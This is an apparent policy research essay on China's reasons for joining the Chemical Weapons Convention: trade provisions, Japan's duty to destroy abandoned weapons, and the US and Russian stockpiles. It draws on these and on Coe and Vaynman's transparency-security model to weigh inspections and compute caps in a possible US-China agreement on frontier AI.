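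China took the treaty's trade provisions seriously enough to write new laws for them. *Bridging the gap* (Huang 2012), a study for a British government programme, describes the rules on chemicals as among China's first export controls and as part of its preparations for ratifying. China issued regulations on controlled chemicals in 1995, added detailed rules in 1997 and lengthened its control list in 1998. Huang attributes China's export controls in general partly to foreign pressure and concern for its reputation, so the new laws don't show that trade was the main motive.

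The timing of ratification doesn't settle the question either. China ratified three years before the ban on Schedule 2 trade took effect, so it could have waited until 2000 with some extra paperwork in the meantime. But staying out had other disadvantages, which gave China reason to join from the start. FAS's *Real deadline, real consequences*, an American fact sheet from the ratification debate, warned that a country outside the treaty would have no seat on its governing body and that its citizens could not serve as inspectors.

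Membership also gave Chinese exporters less protection than Article XI might suggest. The United States imposed sanctions on Chinese companies and individuals in 1997, and in four later years up to 2005, because it suspected them of sending Iran chemicals or equipment that could be used to make weapons.

### When trade persuades a government to join

Zanders, who led research on chemical and biological weapons at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, asked why some governments cared so much about Article XI while others ignored it. Zanders and French concluded that trade benefits can persuade a government to join the treaty only if it has no serious military reason to stay out.

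The argument depends on a concept called functional equivalence, which two rivals have when a type of weapon serves the same purpose for both, so that each would match any change the other made. By the 1980s, the United States kept chemical weapons mainly to deter the Soviet Union from using its own, so both countries could destroy theirs without either gaining an advantage. Egypt's position was different because several Arab governments saw chemical weapons as their answer to Israel's nuclear weapons. A treaty that removed only the chemical weapons would have left those governments worse off, however much they traded in dyes and flame retardants.

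Many countries in central Africa had no chemical weapons and did not fear anyone else's, so the treaty did little for their security. Joining also cost money, so Article XI could be their main reason to sign. The Gulf monarchies lived near a chemical threat, but they relied on outside powers for protection and were some distance from the conflict between Israel and its neighbours. For them, the treaty's security guarantees and its promised benefits to their oil-based economies outweighed the Arab League's call to stay out.

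Events since 1999 have mostly fitted this account. Zanders and French expected Angola, Botswana and Mozambique to join before long, and all three did, although Angola took until 2015. Egypt and Israel have still not joined. Some governments with strong military reasons to stay out eventually joined, but not because of trade in chemicals. Libya joined after a disarmament deal with Washington and London, Iraq after the American invasion removed Saddam Hussein, and Syria under threat of American air strikes.

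Zanders and French do not analyse China's decision, so applying their work to China is inference. If China's chemical weapons had lost their military purpose by the time it decided, it could let trade influence the decision. On this reading, the trade rules helped with a decision that the end of the Cold War had already made easy, but would not have persuaded China to give up an arsenal that the PLA still needed.

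The same reasoning is discouraging for AI. Zanders and French regard functional equivalence as a precondition for disarmament that works only when rivals are no longer trying to get ahead of each other. The United States and China might seem to have functional equivalence, since both want AI for intelligence, planning, drones and cyber operations, but their governments are plainly still trying to get ahead of each other. If the analysis carries over, economic rewards would do little to bring China into an agreement on frontier AI until its government had decided that it could accept the military consequences.

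### AI in China's economic plans

China's AI industry is still much smaller than its chemical industry. The industry ministry put core AI companies' sales in 2025 at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $170 billion). The oil and chemical industry's federation reported sales of about 16 trillion yuan for 2024, although that includes oil and gas.

The government's plans for AI are far more ambitious than these sales suggest. In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI Plus" initiative, which calls for AI throughout science, manufacturing, consumer goods, public services and government. Most of its targets concern adoption, such as getting AI agents and new kinds of smart devices to more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The Communist Party's proposals for the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 endorsed AI Plus and called for "extraordinary measures" to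 achieve breakthroughs in chips and several other technologies. The legislature approved the plan in March 2026.

A new article in China's Cybersecurity Law requires the state to support AI innovation while strengthening ethical rules and safety supervision, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. The legislature's work plans for 2025 and 2026 both included a comprehensive AI law, but officials had not published a draft.

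Much of China's AI investment is going into chips and data centres. Bank of America estimated in mid-2025 that China's capital spending on AI would reach 600 to 700 billion yuan ($84 to $98 billion) that year, with more than half coming from government. Alibaba had promised 380 billion yuan over three years for cloud computing and AI. The state's third national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan to invest.

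*China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (China Money Network, 2026) reports that China's exports in September 2026 were more than 36% higher than a year earlier, and that AI-related products drove much of the growth. These products are probably mostly physical goods such as servers and components. An agreement on training frontier models would not apply to them directly, but it would affect demand for them if it slowed the construction of data centres.

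An inspection agreement could therefore put more at stake for China in AI than in chemicals, even though AI companies sell much less. The chemical treaty didn't restrict ordinary production, so a pesticide factory could double its output as long as it declared the increase. But a cap on training compute would limit the growth of an industry that the government expects to raise productivity in every other industry.

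But AI Plus is largely a plan to spread AI through the economy, and much of that needs only models that already exist. A hospital that wants software to summarize patient records, or a factory that wants to spot faulty parts, doesn't need the largest model that anyone could train in 2028. An agreement that capped new training but let companies run existing models would allow most of the programme to go ahead. Also limiting the compute for running models would cost the economy much more, because every new user increases the compute needed.

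### A market that no treaty controls

The commercial reward for joining a treaty is the extra trade a country can do as a member. For China, this was perhaps a few hundred million dollars a year in chemicals in the 1990s. For AI it is currently zero, because accepting inspections does not make chips or models easier to buy or sell.

Chips are the most obvious thing to withhold, and the United States already withholds the best ones. In October 2022 it barred sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making advanced chips. It tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. In January 2026 it relaxed them somewhat and began to consider licences case by case for chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200, subject to independent testing and a limit on volume. Nvidia's newer and faster chips remained barred.

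Trade remained restricted after the relaxation. In August 2026, a Shenzhen government trade centre's *Weekly Report on Trade-Related Measures and Legal Services* reported that the US export control agency's annual report showed stricter licensing for China and a push to coordinate with allies on chipmaking equipment. In October, AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the chip controls had so far helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, although Chinese companies were finding workarounds.

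These controls give Beijing a reason to build a chip industry that no foreign government can cut off. Beijing has sometimes refused American chips even when Washington was willing to allow their sale. In 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, and in November Reuters reported that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. China seems willing to accept worse hardware for a while to become independent.

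The threat of exclusion weakens each year as China makes more of its own chips. When China imported almost twice as many chemicals as it exported, it had a lot to gain from a treaty that guaranteed supplies. A similar guarantee for chips would be less valuable to a country that makes most of its own than to one that depends on imports. China also has a reason to distrust such a guarantee, because the United States has changed its chip rules several times in four years. But China would still benefit from the best foreign chips, and an agreement might offer them in return for inspections.

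Models are even harder to withhold than chips. Many of China's best are open-weight: the developer publishes the trained parameters, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that lets people copy it, change it and sell products based on it. The Schedule 3 certificate requires the buyer's government to name the end users and promise that nobody will pass the goods on, whereas people can pass an open-weight model on to any number of others without the developer knowing who they are.

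If a group of countries signed an AI agreement without China and copied the Schedule 2 ban, their companies would be barred from using Chinese models. The countries could probably stop a bank or a telephone company from buying a Chinese service, but they could hardly recall the copies of the models already on people's computers. Their own companies would also lose a cheap product. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an article by ChinaTechNews.com, notes that developers around the world have been turning to Chinese models because they cost less than American ones.

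The breadth of the chemical ban would also be hard to reproduce for AI. By May 1998, 166 countries had signed the treaty, so a country outside it faced a ban by most of the world. China and the United States together produce nearly all frontier models. If either stayed out of an AI agreement, members that banned trade with it would cut themselves off from one of the two main suppliers, and might suffer as much as the country they meant to penalize.

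National governments control some access to AI. In the summer of 2026 the US Commerce Department withdrew an export control order on Anthropic's core AI models, according to an earlier issue of the Shenzhen centre's weekly report. So a government can restrict trade in models, at least when developers keep the parameters to themselves. But governments impose and lift such orders for their own reasons, and China can't get better treatment by accepting inspectors unless an agreement provides for it.

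### The technologies Beijing wants to keep

China has begun to restrict its own AI exports. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the proposal would ban the export of 14 of these technologies and require exporters to get permission for the other 26.

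The draft is some of the best available evidence of which parts of AI the Chinese government considers most sensitive. It would ban exports of the core technology behind large models trained on important and sensitive state data. The ban would also cover AI agents that serve national defence, core government work or critical information networks. According to Global Times, the draft also includes designs for stacked AI chips, and AsiaOne mentions computing clusters, which are large groups of linked chips.

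The rules are much looser for ordinary commercial products. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, even if the models contained restricted technology. The controls would apply when a company transferred the technology itself or installed a restricted model on servers abroad. They would not cover technology already published in open-source releases or academic papers, and the commerce ministry promised to simplify licensing for other open-source exports. The ChinaTechNews.com article *China won't stop its AI from going global* reports that within a week of the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed the registration needed to release models openly and license them overseas.

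China's commerce ministry played down the revision as routine and not directed at any particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). There is some truth in this, since the two ministries had last adjusted the same catalogue in July 2025. But the draft followed months of discussion about keeping advanced models in China. Reuters reported in July 2026 that officials were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Trivium China, a research firm, observed that Beijing was moving to limit the spread of China's open models abroad just as Washington was moving to limit their entry into the United States.

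The ministry also cited security, saying it wanted to prevent the misuse of AI systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own, which could threaten critical infrastructure. This concern might make China more interested in an international agreement, because an export ban can't protect Chinese networks from dangerous foreign models.

The draft also suggests which inspections China would find hardest to accept. An inspector who tested a commercial model through a programming interface would see little that a paying foreign customer couldn't already see, but one who examined a government model's training data or the detailed design of a computing cluster would see information that China proposes to keep from foreigners altogether.

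China could adopt the draft and still accept such inspections. Export rules deal with transfers to foreign companies and governments, and an agreement could give inspectors access under strict conditions. China has had an export catalogue since 2001 and has hosted chemical inspectors throughout that time. The ministries were consulting on the draft until 15 November, so the final rules may differ.

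### Why the chemical industry's size did not prevent inspections

A supporter of the chemical precedent could reasonably reply that chemicals were also a core industry, much larger than AI is now, and China still let inspectors in. If economic importance made inspection unacceptable, China would have refused in 1997.

The size of China's chemical industry was partly a reason for it to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, since a country with more chemical companies had more trade to lose by staying out. This refutes the simplest version of the economic objection.

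The size of China's chemical industry also made inspections lighter. The treaty limits annual visits to a country's Schedule 3 and "other" plants, which are the great majority. Under the OPCW's rules, the limit is three visits plus 5% of the country's declared plants of these types, or 20 visits, whichever is lower. A country with 100 such plants can receive up to eight visits, or one for every 12 or 13 plants. China has well over a thousand, so its limit is 20 visits, or roughly one for every 70 plants. This helps explain why inspectors visit the average Chinese plant less often than plants elsewhere.

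AI data centres would probably be inspected more often than chemical plants, which are so numerous in China that inspectors rarely reach any one of them. A developer trains its largest models at a few sites, and inspectors who skipped most of them in a given year could miss an entire training run. An agreement would therefore have to cover nearly all the important sites, perhaps continuously. The visits might still cost little compared with the buildings.

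The chemical industry also helped design the inspections, at least in the United States. The president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association told the Senate that its members had at first shared many of the critics' worries about the treaty. According to FAS's *Industry, business support CWC*, the association helped write the procedures for inspections and record-keeping and tested them repeatedly at working plants. By the time governments had to decide on the treaty, companies knew roughly what a visit would involve and what they would lose without a treaty. AI companies have not tested inspections in this way, and fear of commercial espionage could make them harder to reassure.

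The biggest difference is probably that the chemical treaty required companies to report their legitimate business but left them free to expand it. If an AI agreement did the same, for instance by having inspectors count chips without limiting how developers used them, the chemical precedent would address most of the economic objection. China would be accepting some paperwork and exposure, as it did before, but without a trade ban to encourage it.

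If the agreement also capped training, the economic cost to China would depend on where the cap was and who reached it first. American developers are ahead, so a cap slightly above their current models would stop them sooner and give Chinese companies time to catch up. A cap below the best American models but above the best Chinese ones would force American developers to scale back while Chinese companies could keep advancing for a while. Chinese companies might welcome either cap, but they would be much less happy with one that froze both sides where they stood, because it would preserve the American lead that China's industrial policy is meant to eliminate.

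## What the treaty obliged Japan and the stockpile holders to do

China also gained from what the chemical treaty required of other countries. Japan had to clean up the poison gas its army had left in China in 1945, and the United States and Russia had to destroy the world's two largest chemical arsenals. China had no declared stockpile to give up. Nothing in AI resembles China's claim against Japan. But a limit on the most powerful models might bind American companies first, and Beijing could see that either as a restraint on its rival or as a way to keep China in second place.

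### How a wartime grievance became a legal duty

Japan's army began using chemical weapons in China in 1937 and hid its remaining ones as the war ended. *Social and Environmental Aspects of Abandoned Chemical Weapons in China* (Deng and Evans, 1997) describes one unit throwing drums of chemical agent off a railway bridge in August 1945 and another burying more than 200 drums in pits. People have been finding the weapons by accident ever since. In the worst accident that Deng and Evans record, in 1987, workers in Heilongjiang province found a barrel of mustard agent and, not knowing what it was, set fire to the liquid to identify it. More than 200 people were injured. In a position paper for the OPCW, China (2023) put casualties since the war at more than 2,000.

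For decades Beijing made no progress on this grievance, and it seems to have pursued it very little. The two governments rarely discussed the weapons before the treaty negotiations, according to Deng and Evans. Japan maintained that the 1972 communiqué restoring diplomatic relations had settled all claims for war reparations. It also said that it couldn't take responsibility without evidence that the weapons were Japanese, and that its army had sent only incapacitating agents such as tear gas to China.

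In 1991 the Chinese and Japanese governments realized that the new treaty would require a country to destroy any chemical weapons it had abandoned in another. They began talks, and joint teams sent to the sites found Japanese markings on the shells. Within a few years Japan accepted that most of the munitions had belonged to its army and that some contained mustard and lewisite, which blister the skin and can kill.

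China also raised the issue during the negotiations. In February 1992, about six months before negotiators finished the text, it told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "a foreign state" had abandoned about two million chemical munitions on its territory. There is some evidence that China made dealing with these weapons a condition of joining. According to the minutes of the Japanese government's expert panel on the clean-up, its chair, Seki, recalled in June 2026 that China would not have joined without the disposal of the weapons at Haerbaling, the largest burial site. This is a Japanese recollection more than thirty years later, so it is weaker evidence than a Chinese document from the time would be.

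The treaty gave China most of what it could have wanted. Japan's Cabinet Office explains in *Abandoned Chemical Weapons (ACW) projects in China* that Article I(3) requires each member to destroy all the chemical weapons it abandoned on another member's territory. The rule covers weapons left after 1 January 1925 without the other country's consent. The country that abandoned them must provide all the money, experts, technology and facilities, and the country where they lie must provide only "appropriate cooperation".

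China could make this claim only as a member, because Japan's duty applies only to weapons on another member's territory. Membership also carried a risk, because a member must itself destroy the abandoned weapons on its soil if the country responsible is unknown or has not joined, as Evans (1997) explains in *Destruction of Abandoned Chemical Weapons in China*. But Japan had ratified in September 1995, so when China ratified in April 1997, it knew Japan would have to pay. The treaty doesn't allow reservations to its articles, so China could not accept the clause about Japan and refuse the one about factory inspections.

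The treaty left the practical details to the two governments. In a July 1999 memorandum, Japan acknowledged its duties as the abandoning state and promised to destroy all the weapons, according to Global Times' *OPCW's visit to China offers an objective view* (2026). China agreed that Japan could do this on Chinese soil. The governments signed a second memorandum in 2012, when the treaty's final deadline passed.

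### Why the estimates fell so far

Nobody has an inventory of the weapons, partly because Japanese forces burned their records before surrendering. Estimates of how many there are have fallen by much more than the number Japan has destroyed. Hart, in *The Continuing Legacy of Old and Abandoned Chemical Weapons*, attributes the early part of that fall to joint investigations and site visits.

| Date | Estimate | Area | Basis |
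|---|---|---|---|
| February 1992 | about 2 million | all of China, with 1.8 million in Jilin province | China's own discoveries |
| Mid-1996 | 700,000 | Jilin province | Japanese extrapolation from small samples |
| 2008 | about 350,000 | all of China, with 90% at Haerbaling in Jilin | joint surveys and excavations, according to Hart |
| 2025 | somewhat over 100,000 | Haerbaling only | Japan's experience of digging there |

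According to Evans, a survey team counted 450 munitions in one cubic metre of a burial pit and 465 in a cubic metre of another, then scaled up to reach the estimate of 700,000. At that density, 700,000 munitions would fill about 1,530 cubic metres. If the team overestimated the volume of the pits, or if the shells were packed less tightly elsewhere, the total would be proportionally too high.

Both governments also had an interest in how many munitions were estimated, because a high figure strengthened China's claim and a low one reduced Japan's expected bill. The excavations have supported the lower figures. The two countries had declared to the OPCW that there were 300,000 to 400,000 munitions at Haerbaling, but Japan's Cabinet Office now estimates somewhat more than 100,000. By the end of March 2026, crews had recovered 100,163 at Haerbaling and 83,078 at other sites.

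China's 1992 figure for Jilin therefore looks about ten times too high. If Chinese officials believed it, they thought the treaty would make Japan take over a far bigger job than it was. They also knew how unpleasant the job was, since China had already destroyed or partly treated about 300,000 munitions itself.

### Four missed deadlines

The treaty required Japan to finish destroying the chemical weapons it had abandoned in China by 2007, ten years after the treaty took effect, with a possible extension to 2012. Japan did not destroy its first shell in China until 2010. China counts four missed deadlines, in 2007, 2012, 2016 and 2022. Each time, the OPCW's Executive Council approved more time or a new plan that China and Japan had already agreed on.

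Destruction has gone much faster since a larger plant opened at Haerbaling in October 2022. Japan's Cabinet Office reports that by the end of March 2026 Japan had destroyed 149,378 of the 183,241 munitions recovered, or 82%. More than half of that destruction took place in the last three financial years. Speaking for Japan, Michii (2026) gave the OPCW the same total destroyed in *Statement at the One Hundred and Eleventh Session of the Executive Council*. China doesn't seem to dispute the count. Its figure for March 2023 was 65,903 items destroyed, nine more than Japan's.

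Japan had spent about 586.6 billion yen by then, or roughly $3.9 billion at 150 yen to the dollar. That is about $26,000 per munition destroyed, though the total also covers searching, digging, storage and buildings.

China and Japan disagree about whether Japan is trying hard enough. The Cabinet Office's accounts show spending rose by 18% in financial year 2025, to a record 58.1 billion yen. But Xinhua's *China urges Japan to speed up disposal of abandoned chemical weapons* (2025) cites a Japanese progress report in which spending for 2025 fell by 6.8%. A year later, Chinese delegates said Japan had cut its budget for 2026 by 22%. These figures may all be correct, because a government can budget less for a year and still spend more by using money carried over from earlier years.

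China and Japan also blame each other for the delays. China says that Japan has invested too little and has never provided full information about where its army buried the weapons. Aoki, a former head of the Japanese office in charge, told the June 2026 panel that China must have such information about its own territory and had been reluctant to share it. Another panel member, Miyauchi, said that some of the delays arose on the Chinese side. Japan had planned to finish destroying weapons in Xinzhou in 2025, but could not secure land there and moved the work to Taiyuan, where it expects to finish in 2027.

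The current plan, which the Executive Council approved in October 2022, requires Japan to finish at Haerbaling by the end of 2027. The same deadline applies to weapons elsewhere that were declared before 2023 and are awaiting mobile destruction units. Japan intends to stop digging at Haerbaling in September 2027 and to destroy the last shells in November, a month before the deadline. At Liaoyuan, where two tanks hold a large quantity of chemical agent, Japan was supposed to begin destroying the agent early in 2026 but now expects full-scale recovery to start in 2027 or later.

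Even if Japan meets the 2027 deadline, the clean-up will continue. Crews began digging at new sites in Guangzhou and Ji'an in 2026, and Japanese officials told the panel that they could not yet foresee when the work would end.

### A permanent place on the agenda

Every delay comes before the OPCW, where China can complain about it to other governments. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, by April 2023 China had submitted 53 progress reports on the Japanese weapons to the Executive Council and had held 37 rounds of talks with Japan and the OPCW's staff since 2005. China has also brought Executive Council delegations to see the work since 2013. Global Times reported that on the seventh visit, in late summer 2026, the OPCW's Director-General and diplomats from a dozen countries toured sites in Jilin.

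China makes full use of the annual conference too. Xinhua's *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026) reported that more than 100 representatives from over 40 countries attended a side event on the abandoned weapons that the Chinese delegation held in The Hague in November 2026. Russia's representative supported China and called the clean-up Japan's legal and moral obligation. Xinhua's *China urges Japan to accelerate disposal of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026) reported that China also screened a documentary about Japanese war crimes and the harm the weapons still do.

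China drafted language for the treaty's 2023 review conference noting "with concern" that Japan had missed its fourth deadline, but the conference failed to agree on a final document. The OPCW has not penalized Japan. Still, the publicity evidently bothers some Japanese participants. Kojima, a China specialist on the expert panel, complained that one-sided Chinese statements were spreading internationally because Japan did so little to publicize its own work.

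The Japanese weapons also inflate China's inspection record. Of the 621 inspections China had counted by April 2023, 146 (about 24%) were for these weapons. On such visits, inspectors check what Japan left behind and whether Japan is destroying it properly. China has to admit them and cooperate, but it is the injured party and wants them there. Its acceptance of these visits is therefore weak evidence that it would accept inspections of its own activities.

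In 2023, China asked the review conference to affirm the importance of inspecting the Japanese weapons and to make sure that the OPCW kept spending enough on those inspections. But it asked that any reform of chemical factory inspections place no additional burden on industry. China would have had no reason to treat the two so differently if it simply welcomed inspectors.

### How much the claim explains

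For China, the claim against Japan was probably a bigger reward for joining the treaty than access to trade. Japan has spent an average of about $145 million a year on the clean-up since 1999. Perhaps a few hundred million dollars of trade a year was at risk, but China would have lost only the profit on lost sales and the extra cost of replacing lost imports. China also got a written acknowledgement of responsibility from Japan, which had previously denied it.

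China also probably would not have got this without the treaty. The bilateral talks began because the treaty was coming. Japan might eventually have paid for some of the clean-up as a goodwill gesture, but then it could have decided how much to pay and when to stop.

Only Seki's recollection suggests that the clause on abandoned weapons was decisive in China's decision to join. China had other reasons, including trade, and might well have ratified the treaty even if Japan had left no weapons behind. If China joined mainly to get rid of the weapons quickly, it would have been badly disappointed, because it waited thirteen years for Japan to destroy the first shell and people continued to get hurt in the meantime.

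Delay has arguably suited China, though this doesn't show that China wants it. Miyauchi told the panel that, historical causes aside, the project now benefits only the Chinese side, and pointed out that Japan pays Chinese organizations substantial fees for their help. The unfinished work also gives Beijing a yearly occasion to remind other governments of Japan's wartime conduct. But China has repeatedly pressed Japan to hurry, and Japanese officials say their Chinese counterparts are willing to do more of the digging themselves.

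Inspectors could have supervised the destruction of Japanese shells without visiting Chinese chemical factories, but the treaty came as a package, so China accepted both. If the claim against Japan mattered as much as Seki remembers, China accepted factory inspections partly to secure that claim. In that case, Beijing might also bargain over AI inspections if it were offered something comparable.

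### The American and Russian stockpiles

China also benefited from the obligations of the countries with large arsenals. Russia declared about 40,000 metric tons of chemical agent and the United States almost 28,000, together about 94% of the total that members declared. The rest belonged to Albania, India, Libya and South Korea, which Hart lists as stockpile holders in 2007, and to Iraq and Syria, which joined later.

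The stockpile holders had to destroy all their chemical weapons at their own expense, while OPCW inspectors monitored the destruction plants. Like Japan, Russia and the United States were late. The treaty's final deadline was April 2012, but Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023.

On paper, this exchange strongly favoured China, because the two strongest military powers gave up nearly 68,000 tons of chemical weapons while China had declared none to give up.

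But much of this would probably have happened anyway. In 1985 Congress ordered the US Army to destroy most of its stockpile, which was old and beginning to leak. In 1990 Washington and Moscow agreed to cut their arsenals to 5,000 tons each, although that agreement never took effect. If both countries had kept to it without a global treaty, they would have destroyed about 58,000 of the 68,000 tons. The treaty therefore added the destruction of the last 10,000 tons or so, inspections, and a legal duty that a later government could not easily drop. These additions were useful to China, but much less so than the headline figures suggest.

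The two powers were also giving up weapons they no longer much wanted, so their willingness to destroy old nerve gas is weak evidence that either would give up a technology it expects to win wars with.

### Whether an AI limit would restrain the leader

No country has left dangerous AI systems on Chinese soil, as Japan left chemical shells, and China has no existing grievance that an AI treaty would turn into a legal claim. China does resent American chip controls, and it could demand their removal in return for inspections. But the United States regards those controls as legitimate and useful, so removing them would be a new concession rather than redress for a past wrong.

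The American and Russian stockpiles have a closer counterpart in AI, because a limit on frontier training could restrain the American companies in the lead. Like the chemical treaty, the limit would then bind a stronger rival with little immediate sacrifice by China. But it could also end the race while the United States was ahead.

The kind of limit partly determines which of these China would get. Suppose that the largest American training run uses five units of compute, the largest Chinese run uses one, and both grow fourfold every year (these figures are invented). A common cap of five units would immediately stop American runs from growing, and Chinese runs would catch up in about 14 months. If the agreement instead froze each country at its current level, China would stay at a fifth of the American level for as long as the agreement lasted.

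China's expectations about what would happen without an agreement matter just as much. If a chip shortage meant that its training runs only doubled in size each year while American ones still grew fourfold, American runs would go from 5 times the size of China's to 40 times within three years. Even a freeze at 5 to 1 would then look attractive. But if Chinese leaders expected their companies' runs to grow eightfold a year, they would expect to overtake the Americans in a little over two years, and any cap that held China to the American level would deprive it of the lead. China therefore has less to gain from a limit if it is confident in its own chips and developers.

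Japan faced a similar choice over battleships. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, it accepted a limit of three tons of large warships for every five allowed to the United States and to Britain. Its navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, judged that Japan could not win a building race against the United States, so he preferred a fixed gap to a growing one. Many Japanese officers found the ratio humiliating, and in 1934, after their faction had prevailed, Japan gave notice that it would leave. A country in second place can therefore accept a freeze, but the agreement may not survive once its government thinks it can do better.

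Even a common cap on training compute would not make the two sides equal. American companies would presumably keep the models they had already trained. They might also have better training methods, which the cap wouldn't limit, and more chips to run their models on. A country with five times as many chips as another could run about five times as many copies of an equally good model, to write software or to search for weaknesses in the other's networks. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that a cap on training alone would restrain the Americans only where China was already catching up.

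The chemical treaty required the United States and Russia to destroy all their chemical weapons. An equivalent AI treaty would require American companies to delete their best models. The chemical treaty defines destruction as an essentially irreversible process, and inspectors could watch a plant burn nerve agent. A model is a set of files that people can copy, so an inspector who watched a company delete one copy would not know whether another existed. The company would also still know how to train the model again. A ban on larger training runs would be easier to check than a promise to delete existing models, but it would leave more of the American lead in place.

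China would also have to worry more about late compliance with an AI treaty. Russia and the United States finished destroying their stockpiles years late, and Japan still hasn't finished, yet the delays have done China fairly little military harm, because a shell destroyed in 2026 is as harmless as one destroyed in 2007. But an American company that exceeded an AI cap for six months could use the resulting model to improve its next one, and might keep that advantage after returning to compliance. Beijing would therefore have little use for an American promise unless inspectors could detect a violation within weeks, which would require much closer access to data centres on both sides than the OPCW has to chemical factories.

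## What inspectors learn at a chemical plant and at a data centre

Whether a government would allow such close access to its data centres depends partly on what else the inspectors would find out. A chemical inspector who checks last year's output learns almost nothing of military use, but an inspector at a data centre might learn how a country's best models work, who uses them and how to break into the network.

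### When inspection reveals too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals rarely agree to limit arms races, which are expensive enough that both sides should usually gain from a limit. Fear of cheating is a common explanation, but it is incomplete because a state that meant to comply could let its rival inspect. However, inspectors who search a military base for banned weapons also learn how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman call this problem the transparency-security trade-off.

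Inspectors therefore have to see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their own government would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. If no level of access meets both requirements, the two sides won't reach a deal, even though both would benefit from one.

In the model, a host state might secretly arm and a monitoring state wants to check that it doesn't. In each period the two divide something worth 1 in total. If their agreement fails, they end up in an arms race or a war, which destroys part of the value. The key variable is τ (tau), the chance that the monitoring state detects a secret build-up in a given period, and more access raises it. Suppose that without a deal the two would go straight into an arms race. In slightly simplified notation, a deal then needs some value of τ that satisfies both of these conditions:

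Transparency: δ[λ + (1 − λ)τ] × [1/(1 − δ) − M(τ) − H(τ)] ≥ δλ[N − H(τ)] − k

Security: 1 + δM(τ) − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)H₀] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| τ | chance of detecting a secret build-up in one period | depends on the access agreed |
| δ | value today of a benefit worth 1 next period | 0.9 |
| 1/(1 − δ) | total value of everything in dispute, now and later | 10 |
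| λ | chance that one period of secret effort produces the weapon | 0.1 |
| k | cost to the host of one period of secret effort | 0.2 |
| M(τ) | what the monitoring state expects from conflict after inspecting at level τ | 5 + leak |
| H(τ) | what the host expects from conflict after admitting those inspectors | 4 − leak |
| H₀ | what the host expects from conflict if it keeps inspectors out | 4 |
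| N | what the host expects from conflict once it has the new weapon | 9 |

The left side of the transparency condition is what the host risks by cheating: the gains from the deal, multiplied by the chance that the cheating comes to light. The right side is what it hopes to gain, minus the cost of trying. The security condition says that the total must be large enough to give each side at least what it could get by breaking the deal. The monitoring state could break it by using what its inspectors had learned, and the host by expelling them and arming. (The 1 is the value of the current period, which the two sides have already divided.)

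A deal is possible only if τ_min, the lowest level of detection that meets the transparency condition, does not exceed τ_max, the highest level that meets the security condition.

The numbers in the table are invented. In this example, spying alone would detect nothing. The "leak" is the military advantage that inspections transfer from the host to the monitoring state. The transparency condition becomes 0.09 + 0.81τ ≥ 0.25 + 0.09 × leak. The security condition becomes 9.35 + 0.9 × leak ≤ 10, so the leak can't exceed about 0.72.

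If inspections reveal little, so that the leak equals τ, the host must face at least a 22% chance of detection, and the arrangement stays safe as long as that chance is no higher than 72%. Inspectors with a 40% chance of catching a build-up would therefore satisfy both governments. If the same inspections reveal four times as much, the required chance of detection rises to 36%, but any chance above 18% gives the monitoring state too good an opportunity, so no level of access works.

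If inspections leaked no sensitive information, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the host could give inspectors full access without harming its security. A deal is also easier when the weapon is less valuable. If the weapon raised the host's prospects to only 7 instead of 9, the transparency condition would hold at τ = 0, and the two sides could do without inspectors. China's position on chemical weapons in the 1990s was probably closer to this case. Fairly undemanding inspections can be enough when a weapon has lost most of its use.

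The model leaves out a good deal, including trade secrets with no military value and the domestic politics of letting foreigners in. It also has only one side that might arm, but Coe and Vaynman extend it to two such sides in an online appendix and find similar results.

### Palaces, battleships and missiles

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is the starkest historical case that Coe and Vaynman examine. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also protected Saddam, and he lived in the palaces large enough to hide weapons work. The United States was meanwhile trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime. American officials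 mostly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Spies could count battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Nobody could tell from outside whether a factory that made airliners was preparing to make bombers. Inspectors might have found out, but Britain feared they would also discover how few weapons it had. France would then have had reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

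Cold War talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos. Mobile missiles were harder to count. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have given Soviet inspectors access to sensitive American factories. The 1987 treaty allowed narrower access. At one Soviet missile factory, a sensor showed whether a missile coming out was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

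The Soviet Union also changed its mind because its leaders concluded that their generals were resisting inspection mostly to hide waste and incompetence. How much an inspection seems to reveal therefore depends on who is judging, and a new leadership may judge differently.

These three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off has clearly mattered. Whether it was decisive is harder to show, because the rivals had other reasons to distrust each other. The evidence is strongest for Iraq, where the recordings show what the government was worried about.

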